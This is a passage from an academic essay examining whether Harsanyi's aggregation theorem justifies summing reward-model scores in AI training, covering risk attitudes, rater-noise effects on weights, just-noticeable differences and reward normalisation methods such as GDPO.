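*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about what an AI system should do. It gives each person a utility function that predicts that person's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. It then forms a weighted sum of these functions, and says that considering only such sums "is itself justified by the aggregation theorem of Harsanyi". The paper states the theorem correctly, including the requirement that the overall ordering satisfy the expected-utility axioms. But it doesn't connect the numbers that predict choices with anyone's ranking of lotteries.

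Wojtowicz and colleagues then measure welfare with the same numbers. If one of two options gives Ann 2 more points of utility than the other, and the system picks it 80% of the time, her gain over a random choice is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. The gain would also be 0.6 if the difference were 6 points and the system picked the better option 60% of the time. vNM utilities are designed to describe such trade-offs between size and probability, but numbers fitted to choices between sure options might get them wrong. The limitations the paper discusses are about how well a fixed set of features can represent people's preferences and whether we know which questions the system will face. These limitations don't include attitudes to risk.

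In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias conclude from the theorem that "utilitarian aggregation is justified under widely accepted axioms", despite their footnote admitting that their own utilities don't cover lotteries. They then describe the system they want to train. For each prompt, it should have the probability distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\bar{u}(y)] - \gamma\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}).$$

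The first term is the expected value of the average utility $\bar{u}$. The second penalizes moving away from the original system $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A distribution over responses is a lottery, so the first term ranks lotteries by expected utility, although according to the footnote these utilities aren't about lotteries.

Their method aims mainly to recover the order in which average utility ranks responses. They point out that this order is enough if $\gamma$ is zero and the system always gives the same response. Otherwise, they note, two utility functions with the same order can produce different systems. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, $\gamma$ is 1, and their utilities are 2.5 and 0. Under this formula, the best system gives the first response 92% of the time. If we replace 2.5 with 0.92, the order stays the same, but the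 best system gives the first response only about 71.5% of the time.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two people or countries building a machine to act for both of them. The machine could maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as Critch says Harsanyi's theorem "recommends", and the two parties could bargain over the weights. Critch's utilities rank lotteries by expected value from the outset, so they are the kind Harsanyi's theorem is about. The problem is that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities.

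Suppose the machine will hand out a cake tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. Each gets a utility of 1 from the whole cake, 0.6 from half and 0 from none. Both would like the machine to give the cake to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't, since each then expects a utility of 0.9. But no machine with fixed weights would do this. With equal weights, it shares the cake whatever the weather, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. With a large enough weight on Ann, it always gives her the cake. Critch proves that the machine should instead judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and shift weight towards whoever better predicts what it observes. If the weights start equal, rain makes Ann's weight nine times Bob's, and she gets the cake.

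*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) links the theorem to the common practice of adding two learned reward functions. It says that maximising a fixed linear combination leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes "for correctly specified utility functions". An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative raises one utility without lowering another. Harsanyi argued in the other direction, deriving the weighted sum from a Pareto condition.

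The phrase "correctly specified" matters because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two reward functions are rival estimates of what one person wants. In one example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. One reward function subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and the other does the reverse. The first favours a one-hour flight for \$9, and the second a nine-hour flight for \$1. Their sum favours a five-hour flight for \$2, which neither function ranks first. They would rather have the assistant stay uncertain and ask Alice. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it combines orderings that each count in their own right, and these two reward functions are conflicting evidence about a single ordering.

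### The missing step

Applied to reward models, the argument for adding scores goes like this:

1. Raters choose between sure responses, and a Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score for each objective.
2. Each objective's ordering of lotteries over responses satisfies the vNM axioms, and so does the overall ordering.
3. If two lotteries are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall.
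4. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall vNM utility is a weighted sum of the objectives' vNM utilities, plus a constant.
5. The scores from step 1 are the objectives' vNM utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.
6. So the overall vNM utility is a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant.

Steps 2 to 4 are Harsanyi's argument, and step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5. Step 5 usually goes unstated, and step 1 does not support it. The scores could match the vNM utilities, but someone has to show that they do.

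This gap matters in practice, even though nobody asks a chatbot for a lottery. A chatbot usually picks its response at random from a range of possible ones, so each version that training could produce amounts to a lottery over responses. Training favours the version with the highest expected score, apart from any penalty for changing too much. It therefore uses the scores as vNM utilities, whether or not the developers intended this.

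Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine. One version of a chatbot always gives a plain, sound answer that scores 1 for helpfulness. Another gives an excellent answer that scores 2.5 half the time and a poor one that scores 0 the other half. The second has an expected score of 1.25, so training favours it. But suppose the vNM utility of a rater who judges helpfulness is

$$u(r) = 1 - e^{-r},$$

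where $r$ is the score. The plain answer then has a utility of 0.63, and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.46, so the rater prefers the first chatbot. In fact, this rater would prefer it however high the excellent answer scored, because the gamble's utility can never reach 0.5.

The function $u$ rises whenever $r$ does, so both rank sure responses the same way. The choice frequencies can also be the same. If the rater's impression of each response is its score plus the usual noise, the rater picks the plain answer over the poor one 73% of the time, whatever their attitude to lotteries. We therefore can't learn from more comparisons of the same kind whether the rater's vNM utility is $r$ or $1 - e^{-r}$.

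If the utility for helpfulness is $1 - e^{-r}$, ranking lotteries by the weighted sum of scores violates Pareto indifference, one of the theorem's premises. A sure score of 0.61 is then as good for helpfulness as the gamble. If every response involved scores 1 for harmlessness, the sure response and the gamble are equally good on both objectives, so Pareto indifference requires the overall ordering to rank them equally. But with both weights at 1, their expected totals are 1.61 and 2.25, so the weighted sum ranks the gamble higher.

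Over a million conversations, the average score becomes almost certain, but about half a million people still get a poor answer. Developers who appeal to the average would still need to know how much worse a poor answer is than a plain one, compared with how much better an excellent one is, to decide whether the excellent answers make up for the poor ones.

The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the vNM theorem to justify maximising expected reward. But the theorem guarantees only that some suitable function exists, not that a reward model trained on choices between sure responses has learned it.

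### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Decision analysts have long used separate scales for these purposes. Around 1980, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin distinguished a measurable value function, which measures how strongly someone prefers one sure outcome to another, from a vNM utility function, which represents how they rank lotteries.

Suppose a rater thinks that going from a poor answer to a fair one is as large an improvement as going from a fair answer to an excellent one. We can give the three answers values of 0, 5 and 10. The rater might still prefer a fair answer for certain to a coin toss between the other two, and be indifferent only when the chance of an excellent answer rises to 70%. The vNM utilities are then 0, 0.7 and 1. The rater isn't being inconsistent, because judging the size of an improvement is different from choosing between risks. Dyer and Sarin called the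 relation between the two scales the person's relative risk attitude. This rater is relatively risk averse, while someone with the same values but utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be relatively risk neutral.

On this view, we can use a score as a vNM utility only if two conditions hold. The score has to measure strength of preference, which it does only if the noise has the same size and form for every pair. The rater also has to be neutral about risks to value, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis applied to the quality of responses. Better data about strength of preference would help only with the first condition. For example, the payments that Whitfill and Slocum's raters stated might show that two improvements are equally large, but not whether a rater would accept a coin toss between them.

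One common model of choice would make scores vNM utilities directly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the usual way for AI researchers to represent people who choose well but imperfectly. Under this model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

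where $U$ is the person's utility and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and each option's score is $\beta$ times its expected utility. If people chose between lotteries in this way, a lottery's score would be the average of its outcomes' scores, and step 5 would be true.

However, raters compare single responses, not lotteries over responses, and the expected utility of a sure response is just its utility. Their choices would fit the formula equally well if they did not evaluate lotteries by expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt the model because people depart from it systematically. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and their choices depend on how someone describes the options.

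Scores can reflect a rater's attitude to risk about consequences, because the rater may know exactly what a response is without knowing what its effects will be. Advice to wait a week before seeing a doctor may turn out well or badly, and a cautious rater will mark it down. But training averages the scores of whole responses. Suppose one chatbot gives this risky advice to everyone, and another gives half its users advice that is sure to work and the other half advice that is sure to fail. Each user might face the same chances with either chatbot. Even then, the score of the risky advice need not equal the average of the other two scores, as it would if scores were vNM utilities and the rater cared only about consequences.

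### From people to objectives

So far, we have supposed that someone has a vNM utility for helpfulness. A person can have preferences between lotteries even if no one has asked about them, but helpfulness has no preferences, and nothing is good or bad for it. AI researchers still often apply results about people to objectives. For example, *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies economists' formulas for combining people's welfare to the reward models for different objectives.

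Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a related step, the inference from raters' judgements to people's welfare. They distinguish three kinds of preference. Welfare preferences concern what is good for the person who has them, and Harsanyi's theorem most naturally applies to these. All-things-considered preferences also take account of morality and other people. Elicited preferences are the answers a training method collects. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. The sum of those answers could be a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare, but not to whether the chatbot should reproduce them, because it leaves out the writers' claims.

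Harmlessness ratings are even further from welfare. Raters apply a standard that the developers gave them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the results "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning image, their scores will be wrong about harm even if they report their judgements honestly. In such cases, it might be better to give more say to the people the harm would affect.

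This is a strong objection to reading a sum of reward scores as total welfare, and it adds to Sen's doubts about whether even a person's own vNM utility measures their welfare. But one could give up the claim about welfare and keep the theorem. Its premises concern only orderings of lotteries, and an ordering can represent a standard as well as a person's preferences, though someone then has to decide how the standard ranks lotteries.

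For harmlessness, this is a difficult decision. Suppose one chatbot's responses always score 0.5, and another's score 1 in 99% of conversations and −10, for a seriously harmful response, in the remaining 1%. Here are three standards that developers might adopt:

| How harmlessness ranks lotteries | Steady chatbot | Erratic chatbot | Satisfies the vNM axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected score | 0.5 | 0.89 | Yes |
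| By the chance of avoiding serious harm | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| By the worst possible score | 0.5 | −10 | No |

All three standards rank a harmless response above a seriously harmful one, and the raters' comparisons are the same in each case. But only the first standard favours the erratic chatbot. The second has a vNM utility of 1 for any response that avoids serious harm and 0 for any other, which is very different from the score. The third violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of the worst response makes a lottery as bad as that response. It therefore has no vNM utility, so the theorem can't combine it with anything.

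Pareto indifference also needs a new defence when objectives replace people. For people, it can be defended on the grounds that if everyone is indifferent between two policies, no one has reason to complain if society is indifferent too. This defence doesn't carry over to objectives, because they aren't the kind of thing that can have a complaint. The condition has to rest instead on the claim that all that matters is how the lotteries rank on each objective taken separately. That claim is false if the list of objectives leaves out something that matters, such as honesty.

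Pareto indifference can also fail if the objectives interact. Suppose scores are either 0 or 1. Half of one chatbot's responses are both helpful and harmless, and the other half are neither. Half of a second chatbot's responses are helpful but harmful, and the other half are harmless but unhelpful. For both chatbots, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Pareto indifference implies that the chatbots are equally good. But developers might reasonably think that harmful help has no value, in which case the second chatbot never gives a response worth having. They could keep Pareto indifference by counting harmful responses as unhelpful, but then they would need different helpfulness scores.

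### Versions of the theorem for reinforcement learning

Two papers state results like Harsanyi's directly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to earn reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study ways to rank policies (rules for how the system acts) by the expected total that each policy earns on each of several reward functions. They prove that if any single reward function can produce the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original reward functions can.

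They call this an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, but proving it took extra work. Harsanyi's theorem covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. A system that acts over many steps can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

As Skalse and Abate stress, many reasonable goals don't correspond to any single reward function. One is to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harmlessness at or above a set level. Another is to do as well as possible on whichever objective is doing worst. Except in special cases, no weighted sum ranks policies as either goal does.

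This result assumes that we judge policies only by their *expected* rewards, so it may not justify adding reward scores any better than Harsanyi's own theorem does, even though it needs no people and no welfare. In the medicine example, the assumption commits us to treating the gamble as a 1.25 and the plain answer as a 1. Skalse and Abate recognise that we might not want this, since we might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an even chance of 11 or 0, although the second earns 5.5 on average.

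The usual remedy in economics is to replace the reward $r$ with a function that flattens out as $r$ rises, such as $1 - e^{-r}$. Skalse and Abate prove that this is generally impossible when a system collects rewards step by step. If two reward functions rank all possible histories the same way, and each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the one before, then their totals differ only in their zero and unit. Skalse and Abate allow an exception for settings in which each situation can arise in only one way. A chatbot that writes one response and receives one score at the end fits that description, so its developers could correct the scores for attitudes to risk if they knew those attitudes.

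*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to several people or to one person's competing interests. Pitis assumes that each interest has a corresponding ranking of lotteries over futures that satisfies the vNM axioms, so step 5 isn't needed.

Even with the right kind of utilities, a sum can lead to trouble if the objectives discount the future differently. In Pitis's example, someone values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each later day of play counts half as much as the day before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each later day of work counts 90% as much as the day before. Adding the two gives these totals:

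| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But repeating the calculation tomorrow gives the same answer, so the person plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that if the objectives can have any discount rates, no overall ordering can, in general, both satisfy the theorem's premises and rank plans consistently over time. The problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores a single response, but it could for AI agents that work on long tasks.

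### Tests of whether lotteries get their average utility

Step 5 is a factual claim, at least when the utilities belong to a person or an AI system. We can test it by fitting utilities to choices between sure outcomes, adding lotteries to the options, and checking whether each lottery's fitted utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which the noise is normally distributed and each outcome has its own amount of it:

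$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the utility of outcome $x$, $\sigma_x$ is the size of its noise, and $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. Some lotteries stated their probabilities, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others left the model to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances.

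For both kinds of lottery, the gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller in more capable models. For lotteries with unstated probabilities, the size of the gap had a correlation of −0.676 with a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is the most direct evidence that utilities fitted to noisy choices can behave like vNM utilities. A ranking of sure outcomes alone can't guarantee that they will.

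The gap shrinks, but it may still be large. Differences in MMLU accuracy account for a little under half of the variation in its size, and some of the improvement may have nothing to do with risk. Weaker models gave contradictory answers more often, so their fitted utilities would have been less reliable for both lotteries and sure outcomes. Stronger models might also treat the question as a probability problem and calculate the average. Most importantly, the test examined the language models' own choices, not the human raters or reward models that supply the scores in training.

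Later results don't settle the matter even for language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven recent models. But all of those choices were between sure outcomes, so any increasing transformation of the utilities would have predicted them equally well. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) tested gambles with three possible outcomes and found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, its main rival in psychology, captured the pattern of preferences in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. This is only one small model, but the result shows that we can't take the expected-utility property for granted.

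*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. We can always convert a language model's next-word probabilities into utilities, and those utilities would be stable preferences if they satisfied certain axioms. The paper treats these axioms as restrictions to test, because they don't follow from how the models work.

There is plenty of evidence about how people choose between gambles, and much of it goes against expected utility. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) summarises it as showing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and overweight or underweight probabilities. If raters treat lotteries over responses the same way, their rankings don't satisfy the vNM axioms, and there is no vNM utility for their scores to match. One could still use the utility they would have if they corrected these mistakes, but choices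 between sure responses don't reveal that either.

Developers could ask raters about lotteries directly, as in the fruit example. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 2, 1 and 0 for helpfulness. They could ask a rater what chance of getting the best response, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting the middle one for certain. The answer is 50% if the scores are vNM utilities, and 73% if the rater's vNM utility for a score of $r$ is $1 - e^{-r}$. Answers would vary, but *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering vNM utilities from choices that contain mistakes. Decision analysts also have methods for people who have answered only a few such questions. One, described in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026), keeps every utility function that fits the answers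 so far and judges each option by the least favourable of them.

If each reward score represents an objective, such as harmlessness, the developers would also have to tell raters which attitude to risk to apply. A rater might personally accept a 1% chance of a seriously harmful response in exchange for better answers, but still think they should reject that trade when rating for harmlessness.

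## What do the weights compare when scores are added?

Even if developers could show that reward scores are vNM utilities, Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't determine which weights to use. The vNM utilities of different people have no common unit, and neither do the scores of different objectives. Giving helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of 1 each isn't neutral, because it treats a point of one as worth a point of the other, and the size of a point depends on the raters.

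### Rater noise and effective weights

Apart from a constant that cancels when we compare responses to the same prompt, a response's Bradley–Terry score for objective $k$ is its value divided by the noise in the raters' judgements, $r_k = v_k/s_k$. The weighted sum is then

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k}\, v_k.$$

The effective weight on the value of objective $k$, rather than on its score, is $w_k/s_k$. If the noise in harmlessness judgements halves, the effective weight on harmlessness doubles, even though the developers haven't changed $w_k$.

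Suppose raters prefer response A to response B for helpfulness 80% of the time, and B to A for harmlessness 75% of the time. A's score is then higher by ln 4, about 1.39, on helpfulness and lower by ln 3, about 1.10, on harmlessness. With equal weights, A's total is higher by 0.29, so training favours A. The developers then write clearer guidelines for the harmlessness raters, which halve the noise. Raters now pick B for harmlessness 90% of the time, and B's lead on harmlessness doubles to 2.20. B's total is now higher by 0.81, so training favours B, even though neither response has become more or less harmful and nobody has changed their mind about how much harm matters.

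Developers could cause the same reversal just by collecting more votes. If five raters vote on each pair and each has an independent 75% chance of picking B, the majority picks B about 90% of the time. So a developer who records the majority of five votes for harmlessness but a single vote for helpfulness nearly doubles the weight of harmlessness for this pair.

More reliable judgements deserve more weight when several judges estimate the same quantity, just as a good thermometer's reading deserves more weight than a poor one's. But helpfulness and harmlessness are different quantities. More consistent raters can make us more confident that B is the less harmful response, but that is no reason to think that avoiding the harm matters more.

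To keep the effective weights fixed, the developers would have to halve the weight on harmlessness when the noise in harmlessness judgements halves. They could detect the change by asking both sets of raters to judge the same pairs and checking whether all the score differences had doubled. But they couldn't tell how large the noise was originally, compared with the noise in helpfulness judgements, because doubling every value and the noise together leaves the choice frequencies the same.

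*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) illustrates a similar problem with two groups of people. If one group's preferences were three times as intense, a different option could have the higher average utility, even though everyone would make the same choices.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise the same difficulty for AI systems that act for several people. Doubling one person's reward function doesn't change which policy is best for that person, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward.

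### The chance of a unanimous choice

An equal-weight sum of scores does have one exact meaning. Imagine that one judge chooses between A and B for helpfulness, and another judge independently chooses for harmlessness. Let $p$ and $q$ be their chances of picking A. They both pick A with probability $pq$ and both pick B with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The log-odds that A is their choice, given that they agree, are

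$$\ln\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is A's lead on helpfulness plus its lead on harmlessness. So with one independent judge per objective, A's lead in total score is the log-odds that both judges choose A, given that they agree.

In the example, both judges pick A 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.25) and both pick B 15% of the time (0.2 × 0.75). When they agree, the odds are therefore 4 to 3 in favor of A, and the natural logarithm of 4/3 is 0.29, the same as A's lead in total score. With the more consistent harmlessness raters, both judges pick A 8% of the time and B 18% of the time, so they choose A in only 31% of the cases where they agree. A weight of 2 on helpfulness would correspond to adding a second independent helpfulness judge, but a weight of 0.3 has no such interpretation.

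This log-odds figure doesn't measure the amount of benefit. Before the new guidelines, the judges disagree 65% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the helpfulness judge picks A while the harmlessness judge picks B. These are the cases where developers most need to know whether A's extra help is worth its extra harm, but the calculation leaves them out.

The figure also reflects how reliably judges notice a difference rather than how much it matters. Suppose A gives a correct medical dosage and B gives a wrong one, but the error is hard to spot, so only 80% of helpfulness judges pick A. A also contains a mild swear word, which 99.9% of harmlessness judges mark down. B's total is higher by 5.52, and when a helpfulness judge and a harmlessness judge agree, they choose B 99.6% of the time.

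### Just-noticeable differences as units of welfare

A defender of equal weights could accept that scores measure how noticeable differences are, and argue that noticeability is the right unit for adding up benefits. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed such a unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), his model included each person's capacity for pleasure, so he didn't assume that everyone feels the same amount.

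Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference (JND) as the smallest increase that a person can detect with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10 points. So if the noise is the same for every pair within an objective, a JND is 1.10 points on every objective's scale, and adding scores with equal weights amounts to counting JNDs. In the original example, A leads by 1.26 JNDs of helpfulness and trails by 1 JND of harmlessness, or by 2 once the guidelines are clearer.

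Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive Edgeworth's proposal from a condition on social preferences. In their model, person $i$ strictly prefers one bundle of goods to another only if its utility is higher by at least a threshold $\delta_i$, that person's JND. A smaller difference, such as a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, goes unnoticed. Under their condition, Consistency, if only one person's bundle changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference.

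Suppose we improve Ann's bundle by one JND, which takes her to the edge of noticing. By Consistency, society is then at the edge of preferring the change. The same is true of a one-JND improvement for Bob, whatever Ann has. Each person's JND therefore adds the same amount to social utility $u_0$, and for allocations that differ by whole numbers of JNDs,

$$u_0 = c + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\, u_i,$$

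where $\delta_0$ is society's threshold and $c$ is a constant. A person's weight is inversely proportional to their JND, just as an objective's effective weight is inversely proportional to its noise. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this result needs no lotteries, and it fixes the weights as well as the sum.

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had reached the same conclusion by assuming instead that if at least half of the people prefer one option to another and nobody prefers the second, society should prefer the first. Ng calls the result unweighted utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted. Ng later explained that the two differ only in scaling. Ng converts everyone's utility to JNDs before adding, whereas Argenziano and Gilboa leave the utilities in other units and put the conversion into the weights. Similarly, equal weights on reward scores can amount to very unequal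 weights on values.

The main argument for this unit is that it fits many common judgements about who needs something more. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and a shop, while another driver hardly notices them. A hundred dollars probably makes more noticeable differences to a poor person's life than to a rich person's. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that facts about perception can explain both judgements, so we don't have to assume from the start that the poor person or the disabled driver gains more.

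The main argument against counting JNDs is that sensitivity can be a poor guide to what people should get. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and someone who knows little about wine. The connoisseur notices many more differences between the wines, so counting JNDs gives the connoisseur the better bottle. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur learned to appreciate wine by being able to afford it. Argenziano and Gilboa answer that the other person could learn too, and that the total over many years may be higher if that person gets some of the good wine early on. But someone who can't learn because their sense of taste is permanently weak would still get the worse bottle.

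Counting JNDs also seems to permit losses that nobody notices. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's condition justifies taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Ng replies that their own result justifies the same transfer if it has no other bad effects.

Unnoticed losses are a more serious problem for reward models, because the person who notices a difference usually isn't the person it affects. A coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar loses no pleasure without it, but a patient who takes a wrong dose suffers the effects even if no rater spotted the error. If Consistency were applied to objectives, two equally helpful responses would be equally good overall whenever the harmlessness raters couldn't tell them apart. Clearer guidelines can also make raters twice as sensitive without making anyone more vulnerable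 to harm. So even someone who accepts Edgeworth's unit for people's pleasures has little reason to accept it for raters' judgements.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Developers often change the units of the scores before adding them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the system writes a group of responses to one prompt. The developers subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

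Developers using several rewards had usually added them and then standardised the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this can discard information. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response earns 2, even though it now satisfies both objectives. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward separately before adding them, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales all the totals in a training batch, which contains responses to many prompts.

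Liu and colleagues wanted a more informative training signal, but their method also changes the rate of exchange between the rewards. Adding first and then standardising divides every total in the group by the same number, so it leaves that rate alone. Standardising first gives each reward its own divisor. For Bradley–Terry scores, if the noise is the same for every response in the group, the standard deviation of the scores is that of the values divided by $s_k$. The noise then cancels:

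$$w_k\,\frac{r_k}{\mathrm{SD}(r_k)} = w_k\,\frac{v_k/s_k}{\mathrm{SD}(v_k)/s_k} = w_k\,\frac{v_k}{\mathrm{SD}(v_k)}.$$

Clearer guidelines would therefore no longer increase the weight on harmlessness, because they would double the standard deviation along with every score difference. But the effective weight now depends on how much the responses in the group vary. In the original example, we can set A's scores to 1.39 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and B's to 0 and 1.10. The table shows how a third response affects the comparison between A and B when the weights are equal.

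| Third response's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness | A's lead on helpfulness, in standard deviations | B's lead on harmlessness, in standard deviations | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.00 | B |
| 1 and −5 | 1.94 | 0.34 | A |

A very unhelpful third response shrinks the standardised difference in helpfulness between A and B, and a very harmful one does the same for harmlessness. If there is no third response, standardising turns every difference into 1.41, whatever its original size. With equal weights, A and B then tie whether harmlessness raters pick B 75% of the time or 90%. With three equally weighted objectives, the response that wins on two of them would always come out ahead, as in a majority vote.

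Larger groups preserve more information about the sizes of differences, but the rate of exchange between rewards still varies from prompt to prompt. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by its standard deviation within the group. Suppose the harmlessness scores of responses have a standard deviation of 0.1 for a question about cooking pasta and 2 for a question about mixing chemicals. A one-point difference in harmlessness then counts 20 times as much for the pasta question, where hardly anything is at stake. The effect matters mainly for continuous rewards, such as reward-model scores. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, in groups of four, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four rewards are equal.

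Using one standard deviation for the whole batch avoids this variation between prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this when training image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. One of their rewards was a Bradley–Terry score learned from about five million votes. The others measured whether an image contained what the prompt asked for and, for some prompts, whether it avoided unwanted additions. They divided each reward by its standard deviation in the batch and gave each a weight of 1. One model gained 69 points on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. That is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that a standard deviation of general appeal is worth a standard deviation of accuracy. A batch-wide unit also changes during training. If a system learns to avoid nearly all harmful responses, its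 harmlessness scores vary less, so a one-point difference in harmlessness counts for more.

It is easiest to see why some judgement about value is needed when the rewards differ in kind. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for correct answers to a reward for how fast a model produces text, after standardising each within its group. Standardising stops the reward with the larger numbers from dominating, but it doesn't settle how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for a faster model.

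Several later methods keep GDPO's separate standardisation but adjust the weights during training. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that set the weights according to how much a reward varies within a group, how training is progressing, or whether rewards conflict. Such rules may speed up learning, but they make the rate of exchange between objectives depend on facts about training that have no obvious connection with how much each objective matters.

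Weights can fail even when developers have chosen the units they want. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one whatever its weight. They recommend withholding the easier reward unless the harder one reaches a threshold, so the total is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call reward weights "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs", because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration. They train a separate policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures, and combine them when the system writes a response, so users can adjust the mixture without retraining. But in their derivation, the probability of each response under the combined policy depends on $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$, a weighted sum of the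 rewards, and a penalty for failures. Doubling the scale of one reward therefore still doubles its influence, and the result depends on the unit chosen for each reward.

### When objectives overlap

Weights are also harder to interpret when rewards tend to rise and fall together. Suppose developers train one reward model for politeness and another for courtesy, and raters treat the two words as synonyms. Adding both scores counts the same quality twice. Olaleye and colleagues studied this kind of overlap in a system that learns to use software tools, where rewards for format, length and structure dropped to zero whenever the answer wasn't accurate. They estimate that the overlap accounted for 34% of the variance of the total with two standardised rewards, and 57% with four.

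Their remedy, called whitening, transforms the standardised rewards into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, this divides the average of the weights by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and each weight's distance from that average by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, weights of 1 and 0.3 have an average of 0.65 and are each 0.35 from it. If the correlation is 0.98, whitening changes the average to 0.46 and the distance to 2.47, so the new weights on the standardised rewards are about 2.94 and −2.01. The second reward now has a negative weight, so training pushes it down.

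In general, if the chosen weights are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ at least as large as $b$ and both positive, the lighter weight becomes negative exactly when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

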